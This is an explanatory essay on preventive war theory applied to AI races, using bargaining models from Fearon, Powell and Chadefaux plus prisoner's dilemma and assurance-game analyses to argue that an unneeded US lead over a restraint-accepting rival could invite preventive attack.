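# How an unneeded AI lead can give a rival reasons for preventive attack

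## What an AI lead, restraint and preventive action mean

A preventive attack is an attack by a state that expects to lose power relative to another state and would rather act now than face a stronger opponent later. Writers on international relations have treated shifts in power as a cause of war since Thucydides, who wrote about the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. A state with far more powerful artificial intelligence (AI) than any other might gain a military and economic advantage that other states could not undo, and those states might try to stop it first. A state might bring this danger on itself needlessly by racing against a rival that would have agreed to limits.

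Suppose that two states both have strong AI industries. One of them, the rival, sincerely proposes a treaty under which neither side would train AI systems above a certain size, and inspectors from each would visit the other's data centers, the buildings full of chips on which companies train and run AI. The other state, the leader, refuses and speeds up its AI development. Two years later, the rival's intelligence service reports that the leader's AI systems now do most of the work of designing their successors. The rival's generals think that a cyberattack on the power supply of three data centers would set the leader back by a year, but that the same attack would fail in eighteen months because better AI would be protecting the leader's networks. The leader's president has promised never to use AI against the rival's government, but nobody in the rival's cabinet can say why the next president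 would keep that promise. The cabinet has to decide whether to attack now or wait.

If the leader had signed the treaty, the cabinet would not have faced this decision, or would at least have faced a much easier one. The state in this scene is a restraint-accepting rival, meaning that it would have agreed to limits and kept to them if the leader had done the same. The leader's advantage is an unneeded lead because the leader did not have to race to avoid falling behind. The leader's choice would look quite different if the rival had been planning to cheat. Most of the literature treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival, but the same reasoning applies to any pair of states.

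### Terms

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. For example, a single system could replace both a leading chip designer and a leading military planner. Superintelligence would be far more capable, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. It might design weapons that no human team could understand or copy. There is no agreed test for either threshold, and a few writers think AGI has already arrived. For questions of war and peace, what the systems allow a state to do matters more than what they are called.

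A state has an AI lead when its best systems can do things that matter for power and that other states' systems cannot yet do, such as finding flaws in a military network faster than the other side can repair them. This idea is still vague. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a state must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in one model turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. A lead of a few months in commercial software does not win wars by itself. Small leads still cause worry because, as Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a small initial lead in building more capable AI could grow into a much larger one, most likely through AI that speeds up the work of building better AI.

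The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a position so strong that its holder can impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. A state would have one if it could disable every other country's nuclear forces and prevent anyone from rebuilding them. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make this possible, because the state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They still take the danger seriously, because a foreign government may act on its fears even if they are mistaken.

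Restraint means limits that both sides accept on building more powerful AI, such as an inspected cap on the size of training runs. Patell and Guest use the word differently. In their strategy, the United States would pledge not to threaten other countries' survival even if its AI made that easy. "Non-exploitation promise" is a clearer name for this pledge, because it leaves the leader free to build. Under such a promise, the leader could gain the power to crush its rival, and the rival would have to trust how the leader used it. A working cap would prevent the leader from gaining that power.

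Preventive action is force, sabotage or coercion meant to stop a future loss of power, whereas preemptive action answers an attack that a state believes to be imminent. Israel acted preventively when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, but the Israeli government feared what Iraq could do some years later. The usual example of preemption is Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967, after Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, although historians still argue over whether Egypt was going to attack. A rival that cuts off a data center's electricity because it expects to be helpless in three years acts preventively, but it acts preemptively if its reason is that it has intercepted orders for a cyberattack that night. Preventive action can also stop well short of war. Under the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage alone would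 deter bids for AI dominance.

### The puzzle of war

War is costly even for the winner, so it is hard to explain why two governments that can foresee the costs do not settle for roughly what the war would have given them. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sets out the standard model of this puzzle. Two states divide a prize of size 1, which Slantchev calls territory but which can stand for anything in dispute. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side bears its own costs of fighting, win or lose.

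Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.5, and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average to the leader, and the same to the rival. Together they expect 0.8 from a prize of 1, because fighting destroys 0.2. The leader should therefore accept any share above 0.4. The rival should also accept any division that gives it more than 0.4, which means a leader's share below 0.6. The leader's shares between 0.4 and 0.6, which are better than war for both sides, form the bargaining range. In general, this range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>L</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>R</sub>, where *p* is the leader's probability of winning, and *c*<sub>L</sub> and *c*<sub>R</sub> are the leader's and rival's losses from fighting.

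This doesn't depend on how the prize is divided at the start. Suppose the leader now has 0.7 of the prize and the rival has 0.3. The rival expects 0.4 from war, so it would fight rather than accept this division. But the leader would rather give up 0.1 and keep 0.6 than fight for an expected 0.4, so it makes the concession and the peace holds. The two states also can't both prefer war to the current division, because their expected gains from war add up to less than the whole prize.

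| Leader's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Leader's shares that beat war for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

When the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the whole range moves in its favor. This is a power shift, a change in what each side could win by fighting and therefore in what each can demand. Even a rival that is certain to lose can keep up to 0.1, because the leader avoids the cost of a war by leaving it something.

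If war inflicts losses on each side worth half the prize, any division is better than fighting. This case is relevant here because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either of them going to war to stop a nuclear-armed opponent from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

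If a bargain always exists, something must keep states from reaching it or relying on it. Political scientists who treat war as a rational choice give two main reasons. The first is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff, so the two may disagree about where the bargaining range lies. The second is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will later have reason to break it and nobody can stop it. Slantchev adds that an armed peace can cost so much that a state would rather fight to end the expense. This could also happen in a long AI race. The case against an unneeded lead rests mainly on the commitment problem. Better intelligence and franker diplomacy can reduce private information, but a rival that understands the leader perfectly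 may still fear what the leader will do once it is stronger.

### The United States and China in December 2026

The United States leads China in AI, probably by somewhat more than half a year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. More recently, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months. Chinese sources tend to describe the gap as a percentage difference in performance, which makes it look much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent, and Caixin Global (2026) reports 2.7 percent from Stanford University's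 AI Index.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a test on which every good model scores near the top can't show much of a gap. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent on a set of hard science questions, against 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. CAISI's combined scale puts the two models 460 points apart, which gives GPT-5.5 roughly twelve times better odds on a given task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, also found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. Those tasks bear more directly on sabotage than science questions do. All of these comparisons cover released models, and a government planning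 for war would worry at least as much about unreleased ones.

The size of the gap also depends on American behavior. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) write that part of China's capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips and distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. They would rather ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

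Companies, not governments, build these systems, but a rival may not care much about the distinction. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts discussed AlphaGo, the Go-playing program made by Google's DeepMind. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

The evidence that the US and China are racing to build advanced AI is mixed. President Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues quote both, but also observe that Washington has let Nvidia ship some of its powerful H200 chips to China, which is odd if the US is racing. They judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, though this alone does not show that it would agree to limits. In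 September 2026 the two governments reportedly agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In late November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). None of these agreements amounts to restraint, because both governments remain free to build whatever they can.

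The best-known call to slow down comes from Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed outside evaluators inside companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries and, finally, coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. He rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants Washington to keep its export controls on chips while it talks to Beijing about safety. The September essay presents keeping the American lead as a merit of pacing, but Beijing may not see much restraint in a slower race that the United States still wins.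 China's commerce ministry criticized the plan, as Stan (2026) describes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

### The premises of the argument

The claim that an unneeded lead gives a rival reasons for preventive attack combines several premises and is no stronger than the weakest of them. The rival does not have to be certain of any. Patell and Guest point out that a government may doubt that an AI-enabled decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. A government that gave each of these an even chance, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all three at one in eight. Whether that is enough to justify an attack depends on how much the rival would lose by attacking and how likely the attack is to work.

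Unlike the others, the first premise below determines whether the leader could have avoided the danger by accepting limits. It does not make the rival more eager to attack, since a rival that always meant to race would fear defeat just as much.

1. The rival would have accepted restraint and kept to it, and the leader could have known this well enough to act on it.
2. The lead will cause a large power shift, or the rival believes that it will.
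3. The leader cannot make a non-exploitation promise that the rival has good reason to trust.
4. The rival can see the shift coming while there is still time to respond.
5. The rival faces a closing window: it believes that it can act effectively now but will soon be unable to.
6. Some form of sabotage, attack or coercion would delay the leader for long enough, at a cost, including the risk of nuclear retaliation, that the rival prefers to the cost of waiting.

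## Why a coming shift in power can rule out a bargain

Expecting to fall behind does not by itself give a rival a reason to fight. The leader wants to avoid an attack while it is still vulnerable, so it should be willing to offer the rival concessions. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, raised this objection to older accounts of preventive war, which tended to treat an expected shift in power as enough to explain an attack. If both sides would prefer some deal to war, those accounts do not explain what stops the leader from offering it.

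Fearon argues that the leader can offer the deal but cannot bind itself to keep it. The leader would have to make some of its concessions later, after it has grown stronger, and by then it could insist on terms that matched its new strength. The rival foresees this and gives the offer little weight. Preventive war therefore comes from a commitment problem, not from unequal growth itself. If some authority could enforce contracts between states, they could still reach a peaceful bargain even if one were rising very fast.

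A coming shift in power can rule out a bargain even when neither government is greedy or badly informed. The two can agree about who would win a war today and who would win one later, and each can know that the other wants to avoid the damage. The rival might attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded later. In Fearon's account, it attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" after the shift. Iraq, for example, would never have invaded the United States, even if it had conquered Saudi Arabia after Kuwait, but that conquest would have given it great leverage over a country that relied on oil. Similarly, a state that falls far behind in AI might not expect a missile attack but still expect to give way on trade, disputed territory and its choice of allies.

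Fearon illustrates the problem with 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia could have pressed harder anyway, and Austria would have had to accept it, so the promise was hardly worth proposing. Fearon does not think this logic produced the war by itself, but it probably made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

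### The condition for an attack

The formal model is an endless series of periods. In each period the leader demands a share of the prize, and the rival either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. The leader would win with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> in the first period and with a higher probability *p*<sub>2</sub> in every later one. Fearon shows that the rival attacks in the first period if

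*δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>R</sub>(1 − *δ*)²

Here *c*<sub>R</sub> is the rival's cost of war, on a scale where holding the whole prize for one period is worth 1. The discount factor *δ* (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is how much each period counts relative to the one before. If *δ* is 0.9, the next period counts 90 percent as much as this one.

The condition comes from comparing the rival's payoff from fighting at once with its best payoff from peace. If the rival fights at once, it wins the prize permanently with probability 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>, so its expected payoff is (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *δ*) − *c*<sub>R</sub>. If it waits, the most the leader can concede in the first period is the whole prize, which is worth 1. From the second period on, the leader demands *p*<sub>2</sub> + *c*<sub>R</sub>(1 − *δ*), the largest share the rival will give up without fighting.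 The rival's best payoff from peace is therefore 1 + *δ*(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>R</sub>(1 − *δ*))/(1 − *δ*). If the payoff from fighting is higher, no offer the leader can credibly make will prevent war.

With *δ* = 0.9, *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and *c*<sub>R</sub> = 1, the right side of the condition is 0.01, and the rival attacks if *p*<sub>2</sub> is above about 0.57. The cost of war has little effect because the rival bears it once, while its weaker position would last forever.

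The rival has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting worse terms, the leader would gain nothing from its new strength, and the rival would have no need to attack in the first period. But both sides know that once the shift has happened, fighting would leave the rival worse off than accepting those terms.

### A simplified example

The example below reduces the model to two periods and uses illustrative numbers, not estimates. The present has a weight of 1, and the whole future has a weight of *W* = 9, the total for all later periods if each counts 90 percent as much as the one before. The leader's chance of winning a war is *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 now and *p*<sub>2</sub> later. War subtracts *c* = 1 from what the rival gets, and a war now fixes each side's share of both periods at its present chance of winning. Attacking now is therefore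 worth (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 + *W*) − *c* = 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the rival.

If the rival keeps the peace, the leader concedes everything today and each side's share afterwards matches its strength, so the rival gets 1 + *W*(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>).

| Case | Rival's payoff from peace | Payoff from attacking now | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead, *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.6 | 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 | 4 | Peace |
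| Large lead, *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.8 | 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 | 4 | Attack |
| Mutual restraint, equal shares throughout | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 4 | Peace |

In general, the rival attacks when *W*(*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) is greater than *p*<sub>1</sub> + *c*. The left side is the rival's total future loss from the shift. The right side is the most the rival can gain from peace in return, which is the share *p*<sub>1</sub> that the leader would otherwise hold today plus the cost of the war the rival avoids. Here the right side is 1.5, so the rival attacks if *p*<sub>2</sub> is above about 0.67.

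This also shows why paying the rival today cannot make up for a large shift. At *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.8 the rival loses 2.7, and peace can offset only 1.5 of that. The leader's own share of the future is worth 7.2, so it could later pay the remaining 1.2, but by then it will have no reason to. Handing over something lasting now, such as land or gold, would work only if the leader can't take it back once it is stronger.

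If war also reduces the leader's payoff by 1, a lead of 0.8 that provokes an attack gives the leader 4, compared with 5 under mutual restraint. But if the leader races only to 0.6, it can keep the rival from attacking by conceding just 0.4 of the present. It then ends up with 0.6 + 5.4 = 6, which is more than it would get under restraint. A leader therefore has reason to seek the largest lead that won't provoke an attack, and it may misjudge how large that is.

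### Large jumps and small steps

The same shift may not cause war if it comes gradually. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in five steps of 0.06, the discount factor is still 0.9, and the leader drives the hardest bargain the rival will accept. To keep the peace, the leader must give the rival 0.94 of the prize in the first period, then 0.88, 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70. After the last step, the rival gets 0.1 in every period. Together, these shares are worth exactly 4 to the rival, as much as attacking at the start. If the whole shift came in one jump and the leader bargained just as hard, peace would be worth at most 1.9 to the rival, so it would prefer to attack.

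When power shifts in small steps, the rival is only slightly weaker after each one, and its threat to attack is still strong enough to enforce the next concession. After one large jump, the threat has lost most of its force before the leader has made more than one concession. The speed of the shift therefore matters relative to how much the leader can concede while it is under way.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found something similar for states that bargain over territory, when each piece of land strengthens its owner in the next round. If the chance of winning a war changes smoothly with the amount of land held, the weaker side gives up its land in small slices rather than fight, even though each concession invites another. Where small gains have large military effects, it may lose nearly everything without a war. A rival could lose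 an AI race in the same way.

In Fearon's model, war becomes possible when a state's strength jumps, for example when it gains the far side of a mountain range. The AI equivalent might be a system that suddenly gives one side the ability to find and disable most of the other's nuclear forces. Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after some delay. A rival that has tolerated a growing gap for several years may therefore still attack.

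### One mechanism behind several kinds of war

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalized the argument. Many models of war depend on private information, so that two states which knew everything about each other would never fight. Powell thinks that this misreads some cases. Britain grew more certain about Hitler's aims during 1939, and greater certainty made it more willing to fight, because it had learned that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. Powell therefore gives both sides complete information and looks for what can still go wrong. War is unavoidable if

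*δM*<sub>L</sub>(*t* + 1) − *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*)]

*M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) is what the leader can secure by fighting in period *t*, and *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) is the same for the rival. *B* is the value of everything there is to divide, now and later. The left side is the growth, from one period to the next, in what the leader can secure by force. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which the two states could share by keeping the peace but would waste by fighting. A bargain fails when the growth exceeds the surplus, because the leader will never accept less in the future than it could then take by force.

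In the simplified example, *B* is 10, and if war costs each side 1, the surplus is 2. Powell's condition then holds when *p*<sub>2</sub> is above about 0.77. This threshold is higher than the earlier ones because it assumes the rival gets the most favorable terms the leader could be expected to honor.

| Terms after the shift | Rival attacks if *p*<sub>2</sub> is above |
|---|---|
| The leader keeps the whole surplus | 0.57 |
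| Shares match strength | 0.67 |
| The rival keeps the whole surplus | 0.77 |

A shift to 0.6 thus leads to war only if the leader will drive a very hard bargain, while a shift to 0.8 leads to war under any of these terms. A reputation for moderation can therefore help the leader avoid war over mid-range shifts, but not over the largest ones.

Powell also considers the case where war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. For states that care greatly about the future, the condition for ruling out a bargain becomes *Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *Δ* is the rise in the leader's chance of winning. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a rise of more than 0.11 is enough. If it destroys a fifth, the rise must be more than 0.25. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because a chance of winning cannot rise by more than 1. This limit is the strongest reason to doubt that a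 nuclear-armed rival would start a full-scale war over AI, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that the rival would attempt sabotage it expects to stay limited.

The same condition covers two other kinds of conflict. One arises from first-strike advantages. Fearon compares two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Powell points out that a state that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the opponent. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, no stable settlement exists when a state's chance of winning is more than about 11 percentage points higher if it attacks first than if it is attacked. Cyberweapons that work only against an unprepared network could give each side such an advantage.

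The other kind of conflict is over things that are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded small islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. Fearon notes that the Finns refused largely because they could not trust him not to demand more, and the Winter War followed. Advanced chips could pose the same problem. A state leading in AI might be willing to give its rival chips if that would end the dispute, but the chips would help the rival build stronger AI and then demand more.

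Powell also models the danger Slantchev raised, that a state may fight to end the cost of an armed peace. This can happen without any shift in power. In the simplified example, suppose that neither side ever pulls ahead, but each must spend more than a tenth of the prize every period to keep up. Peace is then worth less than 4 to each side, and war looks better if the winner can stop spending. An even race is therefore less safe than restraint, although neither side gains a lead under either.

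### Bargaining over power itself

So far the leader has had only the prize to bargain with, but it could also offer to limit its own growth in strength. Fearon compares this to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory sometimes let others gain some too, to give them less reason to attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proved that two fully informed states never fight if they can negotiate over their future capabilities as well as the prize, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

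The formal case for restraint is that the leader doesn't have to promise anything about how it would use power it never acquires. In the simplified example, a cap that keeps *p*<sub>2</sub> at 0.5 gives each side 5. There are loose precedents. Chadefaux cites the eighteenth-century French minister Choiseul, who held the French fleet at two-thirds the size of the British one to avoid frightening Britain into an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States gave up its plan for a navy "second to none", although its economy could have paid for one, and scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Neither case proves that restraint prevented a war, since we can't know what would have happened otherwise.

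Chadefaux also explains why such deals can fail. Some capabilities can't be divided, such as a state's first nuclear weapon. Others, such as experience and knowledge, are hard to give up. Economic growth produces both wealth and military strength, so a state that wants the wealth may refuse to limit its strength. Chadefaux gives the example of China, which might not be willing to grow more slowly just to reassure its neighbors. AI has all these features to some degree. The same data center can be used to design drugs or to search for flaws in a military network, and an engineer can't unlearn how to train a model. The proof also assumes that agreed limits take effect, but a real cap on AI would work only if each side could tell whether the other was keeping to it.

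The danger also depends on how much the future counts. Chadefaux's basic model has only two periods, and the second never counts for more than the first, so the other state attacks only if the rising state's chance of winning will more than double. That is impossible if the chance starts at 0.5. A lead that competitors will soon erase is therefore much less dangerous than one that lasts. In the simplified example, a lead of 0.8 that disappears partway through gives the rival reason to attack only if the lead covers more than 5 of the 9 units of future value.

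### What the models leave out

Fearon's model of preventive war assumes the shift in power will happen anyway, whereas an AI leader chooses to create one. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, reports Debs and Monteiro's argument that a rival could deter a fully visible build-up in advance, so the commitment problem depends on what each side can see.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Fearon does so deliberately, but adds that wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits and others suffer the losses are very important in practice. Powell shows that when a government cares about staying in office, a bargain can be impossible even without a shift in power between the countries. Suppose a government has a 50 percent chance of keeping power in peacetime and a 90 percent chance after winning a war. Whoever holds power must give a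 fifth of the country's resources to the domestic opposition. War would destroy a tenth of what the two countries are dividing, and each has an even chance of winning the rest. Each country as a whole would do better under any split that gives this one between 45 and 55 percent than by fighting. But the government would accept nothing below about 67 percent, which the other country would never offer.

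Domestic politics can also discourage an attack, if a failed strike would bring down the rival's government. The leading state's government may not control the companies that build its AI, so it may be unable to deliver a concession it wants to make.

The argument also assumes that war settles the dispute for good. An attack on a data center might only delay its owner, who would rebuild it. Suppose the rival in the example loses 1 unit of value by attacking and holds the leader at 0.5 for a while before the leader reaches 0.8 anyway. The attack is worth it only if the delay covers more than 5 of the 9 units of future value. A rival that expected to gain a single year would do better to take the leader's concessions and wait, unless attacking meant much smaller losses than a war. Repeated attacks might add up to a longer delay, but each would bring its own losses and risks.

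Finally, the models contain no outside enforcer. Real states have allies, trading partners and reputations, which can make a promise somewhat more believable. In the example, a leader that breaks an agreement on equal shares gains 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 in the future. If other countries could reliably impose a loss greater than that, the leader would keep its word and the rival would have no reason to attack. Sanctions might do this to a state that still depends on other countries, but they would be less effective if AI had made the state largely self-sufficient.

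### Applying the argument to superintelligence

Superintelligence could make every part of the problem worse. If it gave the leader a decisive strategic advantage, *p*<sub>2</sub> would be close to 1. The advantage would last, so the rival's loss would be permanent. Outsiders could no longer enforce any agreement made beforehand, because a state that others can still punish effectively does not have such an advantage. In the example, if *p*<sub>2</sub> = 1, the rival gets 4 from attacking and only 1 from peace, even if the leader concedes everything today.

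The rival may have no objection to superintelligence itself. If the leader could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave other governments alone, the rival would be far better off than in a nuclear war. The models above understate what the rival could gain from peace because they hold the size of the prize fixed. Suppose that AI doubled the value of the future to 18, and that an attack would prevent the gain. At *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.8 the rival would then get 1 + 0.2 × 18 = 4.6 from peace, so it would not attack. But at *p*<sub>2</sub> = 1 growth would not help, because the rival would get no share of the future unless the leader chose to be generous. Many governments would also refuse to trade their independence for wealth.

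The rival can't be sure that AI will produce so large a shift, so it has to decide based on probabilities. Suppose the leader gains either complete control of the future or no advantage. If the leader concedes everything today, the rival in the example attacks when it puts the chance of complete control above one in three. If the leader concedes nothing and the two sides split the present equally, the threshold falls to about 22 percent. The government described earlier, which put the chance of its own destruction at one in eight, would wait in both cases. It might not wait if it considered destruction far worse than getting no share of the prize, or if it had found a way to attack that would bring it much smaller losses than a war.

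## When an AI lead is unneeded, and which rivals would have accepted restraint

A rival may have good reasons to attack a racing leader even if the leader had no safer choice. To judge the decision to race, we need to know how dangerous the alternative would have been. Suppose that racing creates a 10 percent chance of preventive action, and that under mutual restraint the chance would have been 2 percent, because the rival might still have suspected cheating. Racing then adds 8 percentage points of risk. Some dangers exist on either path. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues note that its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. They think an AI race would make that war more likely, but only the increase counts against racing.

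The comparison changes if the rival would have raced anyway. Holding back alone would have let the rival catch up or pull ahead, which might eventually have given the leader its own reasons for a preventive attack. If the danger from holding back alone was 9 percent, racing added only 1 percentage point. A lead is therefore unneeded only if the rival would have accepted restraint and kept to it. The leader may still benefit from an unneeded lead, as it did in the earlier example when it raced only to 0.6.

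The leader may not know whether the rival would have kept to limits. Suppose the leader refuses a treaty because its spies report a secret Chinese training program, and the report turns out to be false. The lead was still unneeded, though the leader had a reasonable excuse. A leader that never explored a treaty has a weaker excuse, since an agreement that takes effect only when both sides sign is much less risky than stopping alone. The rival has just as much to fear in either case.

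### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Each side can race or hold back, which gives four possible outcomes. Game theorists distinguish two situations by how each side ranks them.

| Rank | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Race while the other holds back | Both hold back |
| Second | Both hold back | Race while the other holds back |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
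| Worst | Hold back while the other races | Hold back while the other races |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. A rival with these preferences might sign a treaty but would break it if it could get away with doing so. In an assurance game, each side does best by holding back if the other holds back too. Mutual restraint is then stable because neither side gains by leaving it, but mutual racing is also stable because neither side wants to stop alone. A rival is restraint-accepting only if it has the preferences of an assurance game.

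In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that racing to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Their conclusion holds even if each side only slightly prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. But a government acts on the dangers it believes in, so one that thinks superintelligence will be easy to control may still see a prisoner's dilemma.

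### When each game applies

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive a condition that separates the two games. In their model, two countries each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace of AI development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a benefit *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes a harm *c* on both, which can include loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

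If the other country stays at the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is greater than *c*, and an assurance game if it is smaller. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so the gain is 2. The rival's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Outcome | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 3 |
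|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Rival races alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |
| Leader races alone | 3 | 1 |

When *c* is 1, the rival would most like to race alone. When *c* is 3, it would rather hold back if the leader does. But however large *c* is, the rival still races if the leader races, because in this model one accelerating country is enough to inflict the full harm on both. A government that thinks AI is extremely dangerous may therefore still race if another country does.

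With the same numbers, if *c* is 3 and the leader has the same payoffs, the leader does better by holding back when it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. If a leader racing alone also faces a preventive attack, with an expected loss of 1, the threshold falls to one half. A leader that overlooks the danger of attack will therefore demand too much evidence that the rival will hold back.

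Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns from AI in the meantime. If careful development earns more per round than racing alone does, restraint can survive even where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* = 1, careful development has to earn about 0.11 more per round if there is a 90 percent chance in each round that AGI does not arrive, and 1 more if that chance is 50 percent. But racing may well earn more, because better AI sells, and a long wait then gives both countries more reason to race.

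The threat of punishment can also sustain restraint. Suppose both countries stay at the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. If AGI is probably many rounds away, this threat keeps both at the baseline as long as mutual restraint is better for each in the meantime than mutual racing. A rival that would cheat if there were only one round may then keep to limits, because the threat turns its choice into an assurance game. But the threat works only if each side can detect cheating. It also fails if both know which round will be the last, because nobody can punish cheating in that round. Both then plan to race in the last round, which removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first.

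### When the rival is already behind

The RAND model treats the two states as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one of them a head start. Each state either races or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that wins after pausing has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and loss of control lowers both states' payoffs by *C*, which can be greater than 1.

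If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas give three ranges for *C*. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. The lower threshold falls to about 0.8 if the winner gains only 70 percent as much over the loser, or if uncertainty about the technology doubles.

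An existing lead makes agreement harder. Suppose the leader would win 80 percent of the time when both states make the same choice. It would then pause alongside the rival at almost any value of *C*, but the rival would join the pause only if *C* were at least 3.1. Below that value, the rival would use the leader's pause to catch up. If the leader races first and offers a pause a few years later, a rival that would have accepted limits at parity may therefore refuse them.

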